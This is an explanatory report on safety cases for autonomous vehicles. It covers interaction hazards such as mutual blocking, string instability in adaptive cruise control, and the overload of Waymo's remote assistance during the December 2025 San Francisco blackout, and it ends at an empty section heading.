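# Safety cases for autonomous vehicles whose hazards come from interaction

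## Safety cases and hazards that arise between vehicles

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers also call it an assurance case, a broader term that covers arguments for other properties, such as security. In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024) trace the practice to the British chemical industry, where rules on major accidents required sites to argue in a written report that they had dealt with their hazards. Safety cases have since become accepted practice for autonomous vehicles (AVs), which do all the driving themselves within set conditions.

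On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. The rules centre on a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In the forum's session reports, published in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-fail tests.

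Developers write most AV safety cases for a single vehicle or model, but some hazards arise from how vehicles interact. Two AVs can each wait for the other at a narrow gap, and when one AV in a column brakes lightly, those behind it can end up at a standstill. Whether an argument about one vehicle can cover these hazards depends first on what the argument contains.

### Claims, argument and evidence

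Wagner and Carlan divide a safety case into claims about the system, evidence such as analyses and test results, and a rationale that connects the two. The author splits each claim into smaller ones until evidence supports every one of them directly. Here is an invented and drastically shortened case for one AV that turns left across oncoming traffic:

1. Claim: the AV is acceptably safe when it turns left at the signalled junctions on its routes.
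2. Argument: the turn is acceptably safe if the AV detects oncoming vehicles early enough and enters only gaps long enough to finish the turn.
3. Evidence on detection: in recorded drives, the sensors picked up oncoming vehicles at 120 metres or more.
4. Evidence on gaps: in 40,000 simulated turns and 600 on a test track, the AV never entered a gap shorter than six seconds.
5. Assumption: oncoming vehicles do not speed up sharply once the AV has begun to turn.

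Real safety cases are far longer. The preliminary version of one for airport surface surveillance ran to 200 pages (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024, *I came, I saw, I certified*).

Line 5 is easy to overlook, but the argument depends heavily on it. Adler and Klaes (2022) write in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that a higher claim holds if its sub-claims and the related assumptions hold. The argument is also inductive, so its premises support the conclusion without proving it. Wagner and Carlan call such an argument valid when its premises, if true, would give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound when the premises are also true. A safety case can therefore stop being sound even though the AV has not changed. For example, if another company's AVs arrive in town and their software accelerates to clear a junction quickly, line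 5 becomes false, and no test of the first AV would reveal it.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing these arguments, is popular with researchers, although Sivakumar and colleagues report that industry typically writes its cases in free text. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives each part of an argument a shape. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which describes the reasoning that links a goal to its sub-goals. A circle holds a solution, which refers to an item of evidence. An oval with the letter A holds an assumption, which the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and an oval with a J holds a justification. Another shape holds context, such as the routes that line 1 refers to. Lines with solid arrowheads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads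 run to context, assumptions and justifications. The diagram may not contain loops, so a goal cannot support itself, even indirectly through other goals.

The working group acknowledges that drawing an argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) does not show that it is true. In one of its examples, the strategy is to argue that the developers have eliminated all hazards, on the assumption that they have identified all the credible ones. If they missed a credible hazard, that assumption is false, and the argument does not show that the hazard has been eliminated.

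### The vocabulary of the standards

Most of the vocabulary comes from three standards. ISO 26262 deals with harm from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software fault. Developers use it to list hazardous events, rate them, and decide how rigorously to guard against each one.

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF, ISO 21448) covers harm caused by a function that is inadequate even though nothing has broken. Developers use it to find situations the design cannot handle, such as an object the sensors cannot make out, and to keep reducing the number that remain unknown.

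UL 4600 covers the safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle. It gives developers long lists of topics to consider and requires them to keep checking after release whether their claims still hold.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare the definitions in these standards. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour in ISO 26262, and by hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level in SOTIF. Here, "hazard" means any potential source of harm, whatever its cause, because specifying a cause might prejudge the question at issue.

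The item is the thing to which a standard or safety case applies. Koopman and Widen take the item to be one AV and the infrastructure that supports it while it runs, and note that ISO 26262 permits other readings. Adler and Klaes give an example with a wider boundary, a driverless transport system that includes a fleet of mobile robots and ceiling cameras, with a single top-level claim for the whole system. The choice of boundary matters because engineers look for hazards within it.

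The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an AV is designed to work, such as roads, weather and traffic. Those conditions often include mixed traffic, in which AVs, partly automated cars and human drivers share the road, but the ODD need not specify how the others behave. In April 2026 WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, proposed a correction to the safety-case paragraph of the new UN rules because, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the ODD contains no definition of traffic behaviour. An AV can therefore meet its ODD's conditions for road, weather and traffic density while driving among vehicles whose behaviour nobody has considered.

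### A test for interaction hazards

An interaction hazard is a dangerous situation that needs two or more agents to arise and can arise even when each meets its own specification. To test for one, an assessor checks first that every agent did what its specification required, and then that the danger would disappear if only one of them were there. The danger must come from the conduct of at least two agents, so a victim does not count as one of them. When a car hits a pedestrian on a crossing, for example, the danger comes from the car alone.

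In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) lists this kind of interaction, between components that all work as designed, as one of the causes of loss that are growing in number and importance. Leveson writes about the process industry, but criticizes the older tools of safety engineering in general for assuming that accidents happen because components fail.

Suppose two identical delivery robots approach a doorway from opposite sides, and the doorway is wide enough for only one. Each robot is programmed to stop if it detects another heading for the doorway, and to let the other through first. Both stop, and because each still detects the other waiting to pass, both wait indefinitely.

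Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, call such a doorway a capacity-one resource and attribute the problem to symmetry. The robots have the same information and incentives, and either order of passing is equally good. Without something to break the tie, they can deadlock or oscillate, with both starting and then both stopping again. The survey's formal definition requires the conflict to be unavoidable, meaning that every preferred path of one robot must overlap with every preferred path of the other for some minimum time. People handle doorways without much thought because one of them slows down just enough for the other to go first.

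Both robots obeyed their rule, and either one alone would have gone through the doorway, so their standstill passes the test for a hazard between vehicles, provided that it is dangerous. In an office it is a nuisance, but on an escape route, or in a narrow street where two AVs block an ambulance, someone can die without a collision. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a survey of AVs on city streets, argues more broadly that the usual fallback of slowing down, pulling over and stopping is not equivalent to safety where time is critical. With San Francisco's reports of robotaxis obstructing emergency crews in mind, Koopman and Widen want the definition of a loss to include harm that a vehicle imposes on others without crashing. Someone who counts only collisions would treat the doorway standstill as poor service, which seems too narrow, because a patient who dies in a blocked ambulance has been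 harmed.

The missing tie-break can fairly be described as a flaw in the robots' specification, and SOTIF already has a term for this, "insufficiency of specification". But adding a tie-break to each specification separately may not remove the hazard. Either "the northern robot goes first" or "the southern robot goes first" works if both robots follow it. If one manufacturer picks the first rule and another picks the second, their robots will either both wait or both go, depending on which robot is on which side. An inspector with only one of the two specifications cannot find this fault, because each rule is sound on its own and the fault appears only when the two are combined.

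Two other kinds of danger look similar but fail the test. Suppose a car's brakes fail and it hits the car ahead. Two vehicles are involved, but only one has departed from its specification, and repairing it removes the hazard. Or suppose a faulty program makes a thousand cars ignore faded stop signs. Each car would do this even with no other AV within miles, so the size of the fleet multiplies the harm but does not create the hazard. Koopman and Widen cite a real recall of this type, over a driving system that its makers had programmed to roll through stops at up to 5.6 mph.

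A shared defect can still trigger an interaction hazard. If a lost phone signal stops twenty AVs in one street, they all stop because of the same fault, but it takes all twenty to block the street. To limit such blockages, Koopman and Widen suggest that an AV might avoid any road where an earlier robotaxi has got stuck.

Interaction hazards come in several kinds, and one event can belong to more than one. For example, when two robots block each other at a doorway, they also overload a shared resource, because the doorway can't take both at once.

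| Kind | What each vehicle does | What happens between them |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Reacts a little too strongly to the vehicle ahead | A small slowdown grows as it passes back along the line |
| Mutual blocking | Waits for another vehicle to move first | Nobody moves |
| Overload of a shared resource | Makes a reasonable demand on a lane, a charging bay or the remote staff who answer AVs' questions | The demands together exceed what the resource can serve |
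| Incompatible assumptions | Relies on others for behaviour they never undertook, such as a two-second gap from a follower designed to leave one | Each acts correctly on a false belief about the other |

### What "emergent" means here

Engineers often call such behaviour emergent, and the word causes confusion. Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, uses it for behaviour that is not easily predictable from that of the components. Rushby, in *Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides on Mogul's paper, asks whether such failures are "emergent or just unexpected" and answers "Probably the latter". Rushby allows that it may help to treat them as different in kind in complicated enough settings.

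The same slides include a remark that is more useful than either definition, that the properties in Mogul's examples, such as phantom traffic jams, belong to the language of the whole system and not to that of its components. A single car has a speed and a distance to the car ahead, but a jam involves many cars. "Emergent" here describes a property of a group that cannot even be stated about a single member. It does not mean unpredictable. Anyone who knows how each car follows the next can work out whether a line of them will jam, and the deadlock at the doorway can be worked out in a minute with a pencil. A team therefore cannot justify leaving interaction out of its safety case by calling emergent hazards unforeseeable, and it has a reason to analyse several vehicles at once.

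### Why safe vehicles may not be safe together

Even if every AV in a town has a sound safety case when its maker tests it alone, the town's traffic may not be safe. Each case shows only that the vehicle is safe if its surroundings behave as assumed, and those surroundings include all the other AVs.

Computer scientists ran into the same problem with programs that exchange messages. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, write a component's specification as E ⇒ M: if the environment satisfies the assumption E, the component guarantees M. To conclude that a system of such components has some desired property, they set three conditions:

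1. If every component keeps its guarantee, the system has the property.
2. The guarantees of the other components, together with whatever one assumes about the outside world, make each component's assumption true.
3. Each component meets its own specification.

A safety case for a single vehicle addresses the third condition. The first condition fails in amplification and overload, where every vehicle meets its guarantee but the guarantees together do not ensure smooth traffic or a free telephone line. The second fails when the vehicles' assumptions are incompatible.

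Mutual blocking is stranger because it can satisfy all three. Abadi and Lamport point out that the reasoning is circular, since each component's guarantee rests on an assumption that rests on the other's guarantee. This circularity is sometimes harmless. Suppose one component guarantees that it will never send a 1 as long as it never receives a 2, and the other guarantees that it will never send a 2 as long as it never receives a 1. When they are connected, neither signal is ever sent, because one component would have to break its guarantee first, while the other was still keeping its own. In a later paper, *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport build this into the specification by requiring the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption.

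With "eventually" in place of "never", the first component must eventually send a 1 if it eventually receives a 2, and the second must eventually send a 2 if it eventually receives a 1. Like the two robots at the door, both can wait forever without violating their specifications, because neither receives the message that would require it to act.

Logicians call a requirement that something never happens a safety property, and a requirement that something eventually happens a liveness property. These terms are confusing when applied to roads, where a liveness failure can be deadly. Abadi and Lamport observe that a system that does nothing satisfies any safety property, and an AV that stops whenever it is uncertain comes close to being such a system.

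If AVs rely on one another only for "never" promises, and the promises match, the circular argument holds. Mixed traffic weakens it because human drivers have promised nothing. Abadi and Lamport stress that an assumption about the environment does not constrain it. For example, a programmer may assume that the user never presses two keys at once, but the program cannot prevent the user from doing so. The inductive character of a safety case weakens the argument further, because the proof needs promises that hold without exception and the evidence can at best show that they nearly always hold.

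Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) does not allow loops in an argument. If the safety case for one AV relies on a second AV behaving well, and the second's case relies on the first behaving well, combining the two cases in one diagram would make a goal support itself. Combining them requires breaking the loop, perhaps with a rule of the road that each vehicle follows regardless of what the other does.

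## How stable cars make unstable traffic

Amplification has the clearest mathematics of the interaction hazards, because a short formula shows whether a line of vehicles will enlarge a disturbance. The line is string stable if a change in speed does not grow as it passes from each vehicle to the one behind. Without string stability, light braking at the front can become a stop-and-go wave, in which drivers far behind slow to a crawl and speed up again for no visible reason.

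Most of the evidence concerns adaptive cruise control (ACC), which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set distance from the car ahead. A car with ACC is not an AV, since a human driver still supervises it. But an AV also has to follow other vehicles, and its designers must also decide how strongly it should react to them.

### The condition for string stability

Suppose every car in a line sets its acceleration by the same rule:

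acceleration = k_p(gap − h·v) + k_v(v_ahead − v)

Here v is the car's own speed and v_ahead is the speed of the car in front. The target distance is h·v, where h is the time gap in seconds. The gain k_p sets how strongly the car corrects errors in distance, and k_v sets how strongly it reacts to a difference in speed.

Now treat each speed as a small deviation from steady flow, and call its Laplace transform V. The transform replaces differentiation with multiplication by s. Since the gap changes at the rate v_ahead − v, the rule becomes

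s·V = k_p((V_ahead − V)/s − h·V) + k_v(V_ahead − V)

Multiplying by s and collecting terms gives the ratio of a car's speed deviation to that of the car ahead:

G(s) = V/V_ahead = (k_v s + k_p) / (s² + (k_v + k_p h)s + k_p)

If k_p, k_v and h are all positive, both roots of the denominator have negative real parts, so a single car behind a steady leader is stable. After any small disturbance, it settles back to the leader's speed and the right distance.

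String stability demands more. Let the leader's speed swing at ω radians per second, and put s = iω. The size of G is then the follower's swing divided by the leader's, and it is at most 1 when

k_p² + k_v²ω² ≤ (k_p − ω²)² + (k_v + k_p h)²ω²

Most of the terms cancel, which leaves ω² + k_p²h² + 2k_p k_v h − 2k_p ≥ 0. This has to hold for arbitrarily slow swings, where ω² contributes almost nothing, so the condition is

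k_p h² + 2k_v h ≥ 2

With k_p = 0.2, k_v = 0.3 and h = 1.2 seconds, each car is stable alone, but the left-hand side is only about 1.0. The gain peaks at about 1.12 near 0.3 radians per second, or one cycle every 21 seconds. If the leader's speed repeatedly dips by 1 m/s at that frequency, the tenth follower's speed dips by 1.12¹⁰, or about 3.1 m/s. A single short dip usually grows more slowly, because it mixes many frequencies and the cars damp the high ones.

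Raising k_v to 0.8 increases the left-hand side to 2.2, which fixes the problem. Lengthening the time gap to 2 seconds also fixes it, but fewer cars then fit in the lane.

### Tests of commercial cruise control

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. A lead car changed its speed on a fixed schedule while the test car followed on ACC. In some runs the leader alternated between 55 and 49 mph, holding each speed for at least 30 seconds, and in others it slowed by 6 to 20 mph for five seconds. The researchers then fitted a model to each car's response, using the rule above plus a minimum distance at standstill and a sensor delay.

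All seven cars were string unstable by a clear margin at both their shortest and longest following settings. With the fitted gains, the left-hand side of the condition is between 0.3 and 0.9 in every case, even with the delay left out.

To check the result on the road, Gunter and colleagues drove seven identical cars in a line behind a leader at 50 mph, all with ACC at the shortest setting. When the leader slowed by 6 mph, each car braked more than the one in front, and the last slowed by 25 mph. That took it below the minimum speed for its ACC, which switched off and left the driver in control. The simulation had predicted a drop of 21 mph, so the fitted model underestimated the slowdown in this test.

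If a dip in speed grows from 6 to 25 mph over seven cars, each car increases it by about 23% on average. At that rate, the first follower turns a 6 mph dip into one of a little over 7 mph, an increase its driver would hardly notice.

AA4CC, a control-engineering group in Prague, tested several commercial cars driving in a line. When the lead car slowed from 60 to 50 km/h for about five seconds, cars near the back slowed to 30 km/h, then sped up to about 80, their set cruising speed, before settling at 60.

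A line of string-unstable cars can still damp some disturbances. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found that the adaptive cruise control on a 2015 electric car was string unstable, yet their model of the car showed that moderately long lines of such cars would damp some disturbances. A manufacturer could therefore test a short line of its cars in a few manoeuvres, see the disturbance shrink, and wrongly conclude that the cars are string stable.

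### Calming traffic with a few cars

Under the same mathematics, one well-designed car can absorb a wave. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around. Human drivers controlled the speed of all but one. The researchers told them to drive as if in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened. Waves appeared in every run, without any bottleneck or lane change. The researchers then switched the remaining car to a strategy of holding roughly the average speed of the traffic. A gap opened when the car ahead sped up and closed when that car slowed, so the controlled car seldom had to brake.

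Here are the results, comparing the first period with waves to the best period under control:

| Control of the one car | Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | Heavy braking (events per vehicle-km) | Throughput (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software holding a speed chosen by an observer | 3.31 → 0.64 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| Trained human holding a speed chosen by an observer | 2.36 → 1.19 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
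| Software estimating the average speed itself | 3.85 → 1.74 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The controller had to be set to the right speed. In the first run, 7.5 m/s worked best. A wave returned when the researchers raised the setting to 8 m/s, slightly faster than the traffic, and also when they switched the controller off.

A ring has no lane changes or exits, so in November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium of universities tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, using 100 specially equipped cars in the morning rush hour. According to the project's final report, *CIRCLES*, the cars made up roughly 2% of the traffic around them. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, published in February 2025, describes a central planner that used live traffic data to set target speeds and sent them to the cars over the mobile network. Software in each car overrode the factory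 ACC to follow those speeds as far as conditions allowed.

In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) used 276 roadside cameras to reconstruct the path of every vehicle near a single controlled Toyota RAV4 as it met a traffic wave. The variance of speed was 52% lower in the 400 metres behind the car than in the 1,400 metres in front. Oscillations reappeared about 600 metres back, and there was no reduction over the whole 1,400 metres behind the car. In a lane without a controlled car, the wave continued uninterrupted.

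Project leaders had told the trade magazine Roads & Bridges, in *I-24 Traffic Experiment Utilizes Technology to Study Traffic Jams*, that one such car could improve the flow for 100 cars around it. The RAV4's record supports only a strong local effect on one wave in one lane. It does show that standard ACC sensors are good enough to produce that effect, so the commercial systems were unstable because of how their designers had tuned them, not because of the limits of their sensors.

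### Are human drivers any better?

Gunter and colleagues left open the possibility that string-unstable automation could still improve traffic, if human drivers amplify disturbances even more. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that humans are better at damping disturbances. In an experiment in Hefei, China, 25 drivers followed one another at around 39 km/h, and small disturbances faded as they passed back along the line. In a matching simulation of ACC cars, the disturbances grew into six bands of slow traffic.

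One proposed explanation is that human drivers don't keep a constant time gap. Above a certain speed, the largest gaps they leave grow faster as speed increases, and the extra distance lets them respond gently to a slowdown. Data on 22 production adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems show no such change in how quickly the gap grows with speed.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because only the human data came from a road. Zhou and colleagues explain that no large dataset of ACC platoons in natural traffic exists, so they simulated the ACC half with parameters from the tests of 2018 cars. Their human result also seems to contradict the ring experiment, where human drivers produced waves every time. The difference may be largely due to the instructions, since the ring drivers were told to close any gap. On a ring, each disturbance also travels back to the car that began it.

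Studies of automation show the same disagreement, which *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) attributes partly to researchers' assumptions. Studies of vehicles that communicate, or that run software written to stabilize traffic, often report gains, but tests of vehicles with commercial ACC and of AVs now on the road have found cautious gaps, delayed responses and string instability. If a safety case for one of the tested vehicles cites the studies that report gains, it relies on evidence about a different design.

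### When a wave is a safety hazard

In the worked example, the tenth follower brakes gently, never harder than about 0.9 m/s². At 25 m/s its target distance is 30 metres, and the actual distance varies by about 5 metres either way. The passengers lose some time and comfort but are in no danger. In a longer line, however, the distance given by the formula would reach zero at around the 26th follower. Speed limits and emergency braking would make real cars depart from the formula well before that, but the calculation shows how a fault that is harmless in a short line can be dangerous in a long one.

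The controller in the Nashville RAV4 suggests where to draw the boundary. Hayat and colleagues built in a maximum safe speed, from which the car can always stop in time even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can:

v_safe = √(2b(d − d₀ + v_ahead²/(2b_ahead)))

Here d is the distance to the car ahead, d₀ is a reserve, and b and b_ahead are the strongest braking that each car can manage. If every car stays below this speed, a wave cannot by itself cause a rear-end collision, however large it grows, so it is only a delay. (For an ambulance caught in it, of course, the delay may be dangerous enough.)

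This guarantee does not cover unsafe lane changes, and the formula allows no time for reacting. Reaction time matters because the delays fitted to the commercial systems ran from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds, and a car at 25 m/s travels almost 25 metres in 0.99 seconds. *Linearized Theory of Traffic Flow (2014)* describes how delay turns a slowdown into a hazard. A driver who reacts late must brake harder than the driver in front to avoid a collision, and so must the next. The first driver to reach the physical limit of braking is likely to be well back in the line, behind cars that all stopped safely.

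A wave can also create danger by pushing an assistance system outside its working range. This happened to the last car in the platoon test, whose driver had to take over during the sharpest braking in the line. In *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), a road test of driver assistance in heavy traffic, the American motoring organization AAA found that drivers frequently had to intervene. It asked manufacturers to improve the response to cars cutting in. An AV has no driver to take over, so its safety case has to show that the vehicle itself can cope with the deepest wave it may meet.

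Crash statistics also suggest that stop-and-go waves are dangerous, but the evidence is thin. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (2025) cites research linking the waves to a substantially higher risk of accidents. The waves travel against the traffic at 10 to 20 km/h, some for as far as 50 kilometres, so drivers arriving at speed meet a queue that is moving towards them. *Investigating the Relationship between Freeway Rear-end Crash Rates and Macroscopically Modelled Reaction* (2020) cites earlier studies that found a strong association between rear-end crashes and unstable traffic. But dense traffic makes both waves and crashes more likely, so these associations don't show how many crashes eliminating the waves would prevent.

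The fall in heavy braking on the ring is more direct evidence of causation, because the researchers switched the control on and off. But they counted braking as heavy if it exceeded a threshold based on typical deceleration during the waves, and on a slow track braking that hard is far from a near-crash.

Cars with ACC also differ a good deal in how safely they follow. In *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed about 40 hours of European test data. They found that electric cars using ACC had over 85% fewer critical safety events than combustion cars using ACC, even though the electric cars followed more closely. The data included 269 electric followers but only 57 combustion ones. Because the researchers split each platoon into pairs, the result is better evidence about the risk between neighbouring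 cars than about the disturbance that reaches the end of a long line.

### What a test of one car would have to measure

A car can keep its distance, avoid every collision and still amplify traffic waves, so a test that checks only spacing and collisions will miss the problem. Two cars are enough to reveal it. In Vanderbilt University's *Road test proves adaptive cruise control can add to traffic jam problem*, Benjamin Seibold, one of the researchers on the commercial ACC tests, says that each time "the following vehicle slowed down more than the leader". A test should therefore measure the follower's change in speed divided by the leader's.

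The leader has to vary its speed slowly enough to reveal amplification. The cars in the worked example amplify speed swings that take longer than about 14 seconds and damp faster ones, so a tester who only brakes sharply may miss the problem. The test also has to cover every following setting and a range of speeds, and to treat braking and accelerating separately. One hybrid in the commercial tests braked well but accelerated so modestly that a single set of gains described it poorly.

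The pass mark has to be strict because the ratios multiply. If each car's swing is 5% larger than that of the car ahead, thirty such cars in a row enlarge the swing more than fourfold. An excess of 5% is large enough to measure. On a 6 mph swing it is about 0.13 m/s, and the satellite receivers in the commercial tests were accurate to 0.002 m/s.

Because the ratios multiply, the product for the whole line cannot exceed 1 if every car keeps its ratio at or below 1 at all frequencies, even when the cars come from manufacturers that have not coordinated. A manufacturer can therefore claim string stability in the safety case for a single vehicle, whereas the tie-break at the doorway worked only if both robots used the same one. The claim covers small disturbances among vehicles that each respond only to the one ahead, so truck platoons linked by radio need a different analysis. A string-stable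 car also cannot prevent a human driver further back from starting a new wave.

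## Robotaxi fleets that block, overload and fail together

Most of the evidence on amplification comes from planned experiments, but overload and mutual blocking have happened unplanned on city streets, mainly among the cars of Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company. Robotaxis stall for different reasons, even when the stalls look alike on video. Only some of these cases count as interaction hazards, in which every vehicle meets its specification and none would be dangerous alone.

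### The power cut of 20 December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks for confirmation that it may cross and waits for a reply from remote assistance, the human staff who answer an AV's questions without driving it. Three days later, Waymo reported in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its fleet had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog.

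Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, and for several hours the cars coped without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests from the cars began to far exceed their usual volume. Replies slowed, and some cars waited for one at junctions where the signals were dark. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

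Each waiting car did what Waymo had designed it to do. A car that requests confirmation gets a prompt answer when few others are asking, so the long delays occurred only because many cars sent requests at once. The backlog therefore passes the test as an overload of a shared resource. In Abadi and Lamport's terms, each car operated under the assumption that someone would answer promptly, and requests from the rest of the fleet made that assumption false.

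Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the outage was an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. If so, a safety case that covers only the car cannot address it. Koopman and Widen's wider definition of the item, one AV plus its supporting infrastructure, would bring the assistants into the safety case, but not the hundreds of other cars that need their help at the same time.

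### A worked example of the backlog

Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants and each request takes one minute to answer. (All numbers here are invented.) On an ordinary day, each car sends 0.5 requests per hour, so the 400 hourly requests keep about 7 assistants busy.

In a blackout, each car sends 6 requests per hour of driving. The fleet now sends 4,800 requests an hour, which would take 80 assistants to answer. The 20 on duty can answer 1,200, so the queue begins to grow by 3,600 requests an hour, or one car every second.

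The queue can't keep growing at that rate, because a waiting car sends no further requests. It settles when the cars still moving send as many requests as the assistants can answer. That happens with 200 moving cars, which send 200 × 6 = 1,200 requests an hour. The other 600 are standing in the street, and each waits half an hour (600 ÷ 1,200). The queue reaches half this length in about seven minutes, which leaves managers little time to react.

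The table shows where the queue settles for different fleets, always with 20 assistants:

| Cars | Requests per car per hour of driving | Assistants needed | Cars standing | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.5 | 7 | About 7 | About 1 minute |
| 800 | 3 | 40 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 800 | 6 | 80 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 100 | 6 | 10 | About 9 | About 1 minute |

A fleet of 100 cars gets through the same blackout without a backlog. Its operator could truthfully state in a safety case that cars get an answer within about a minute, even in a power cut, but the claim would become false as the fleet grew. Something like this seems to have happened at Waymo. The company says in its post that it set up the confirmation checks early in its deployment, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it is now refining them to match its current scale. A test with one car would not have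 revealed the problem, because a single car has no others to wait behind.

The invented ratio of 40 cars per assistant is close to the real one. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. But Waymo did not say in its filing how many requests arrived that evening or how long each took to answer, so the example illustrates the mechanism without reconstructing the event.

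### What the outage did to the city

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Only 829 Waymos drove in the area during those hours, so SFCTA, the county transportation authority, confuses stops with cars when it writes that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled. Some stops were unrelated to dark signals, such as when a car waited in ordinary congestion. Over 96% of all the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, at least 63 by SFCTA's count. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

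A few cars did the most serious harm. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation where the outage began. SFCTA does not report any resulting injuries. In January, Waymo's representative had told the state commission only of a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

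It is not clear how much of this harm came from the backlog. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), a deputy fire chief described a Waymo that entered an area it was supposed to avoid and encroached on the crew's scene, so a firefighter had to deal with it. A car can do that in a city with no other AVs, so this incident fails the test. The ambulance may have been stuck behind a car that was waiting for an answer, but the public accounts don't establish that.

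The outage overloaded other lines to Waymo as well. The city's emergency department called the company's first-responder hotline 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes a passenger whose car stopped before a busy junction, and who tried customer support for about three minutes, gave up and walked the last couple of blocks home. In a blackout, the hotline gets busy at the same time as remote assistance, which limits its value in a safety case as a backup for when a car cannot get help by itself. Waymo blamed the same surge in requests for the slow answers on both.

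Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, and a product director told the hearing that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. In the invented example, reducing the number of requests works much better than hiring more assistants. Doubling them to 40 still leaves 400 cars stopped, whereas 20 are enough if each car sends fewer than 1.5 requests an hour.

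The change removes a human check, so if the software misjudges some unusual type of junction when the traffic lights are out, every car in the marked region may make the same mistake. Waymo would then have reduced the risk of overload by accepting a larger risk from shared defects.

### Robotaxis in each other's way

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points out that images of the outage show some robotaxis blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing certain cars first. Smith thinks this may be difficult under an approach that "treats each AV as independent rather than as part of a broader system".

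The order in which an assistant answers cars matters even in a simple queue. Suppose two cars are waiting for answers at a junction, one directly behind the other. If the assistant answers the rear car first, that car still cannot move, and the answer may be out of date by the time it can. An assistant who sees each car separately has no reason to avoid this, and so wastes time when it is scarce.

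Smith also suggested why the cars had stopped, but labelled the explanations as speculation. The power cut might have knocked out wireless communications, the cars might have rejected the assistants' recommendations, or Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account of a backlog makes a complete loss of communications unlikely, since the requests evidently got through. Poor queue management remains possible. Waymo told the March hearing that it had begun to triage operational problems, which would be a sensible response to poor queue management but does not prove that it occurred.

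The images also do not show a true deadlock like the one at the doorway, where each robot was waiting for the other, because a car stuck behind another is only waiting its turn.

A video from earlier that month, shared as a "Waymo standoff", looks more like the doorway. It shows two Waymos nose to nose in a residential street, blocking a third that is coming downhill, as they would have blocked a human driver. The two cars had probably stopped because they had touched, not because each was giving way. In KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Waymo explains that they made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn on a dead-end street. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* reports that both were empty and that staff later drove them back to the depot. The collision also suggests that at least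 one of them departed from its specification, in which case the incident fails the first part of the test.

### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

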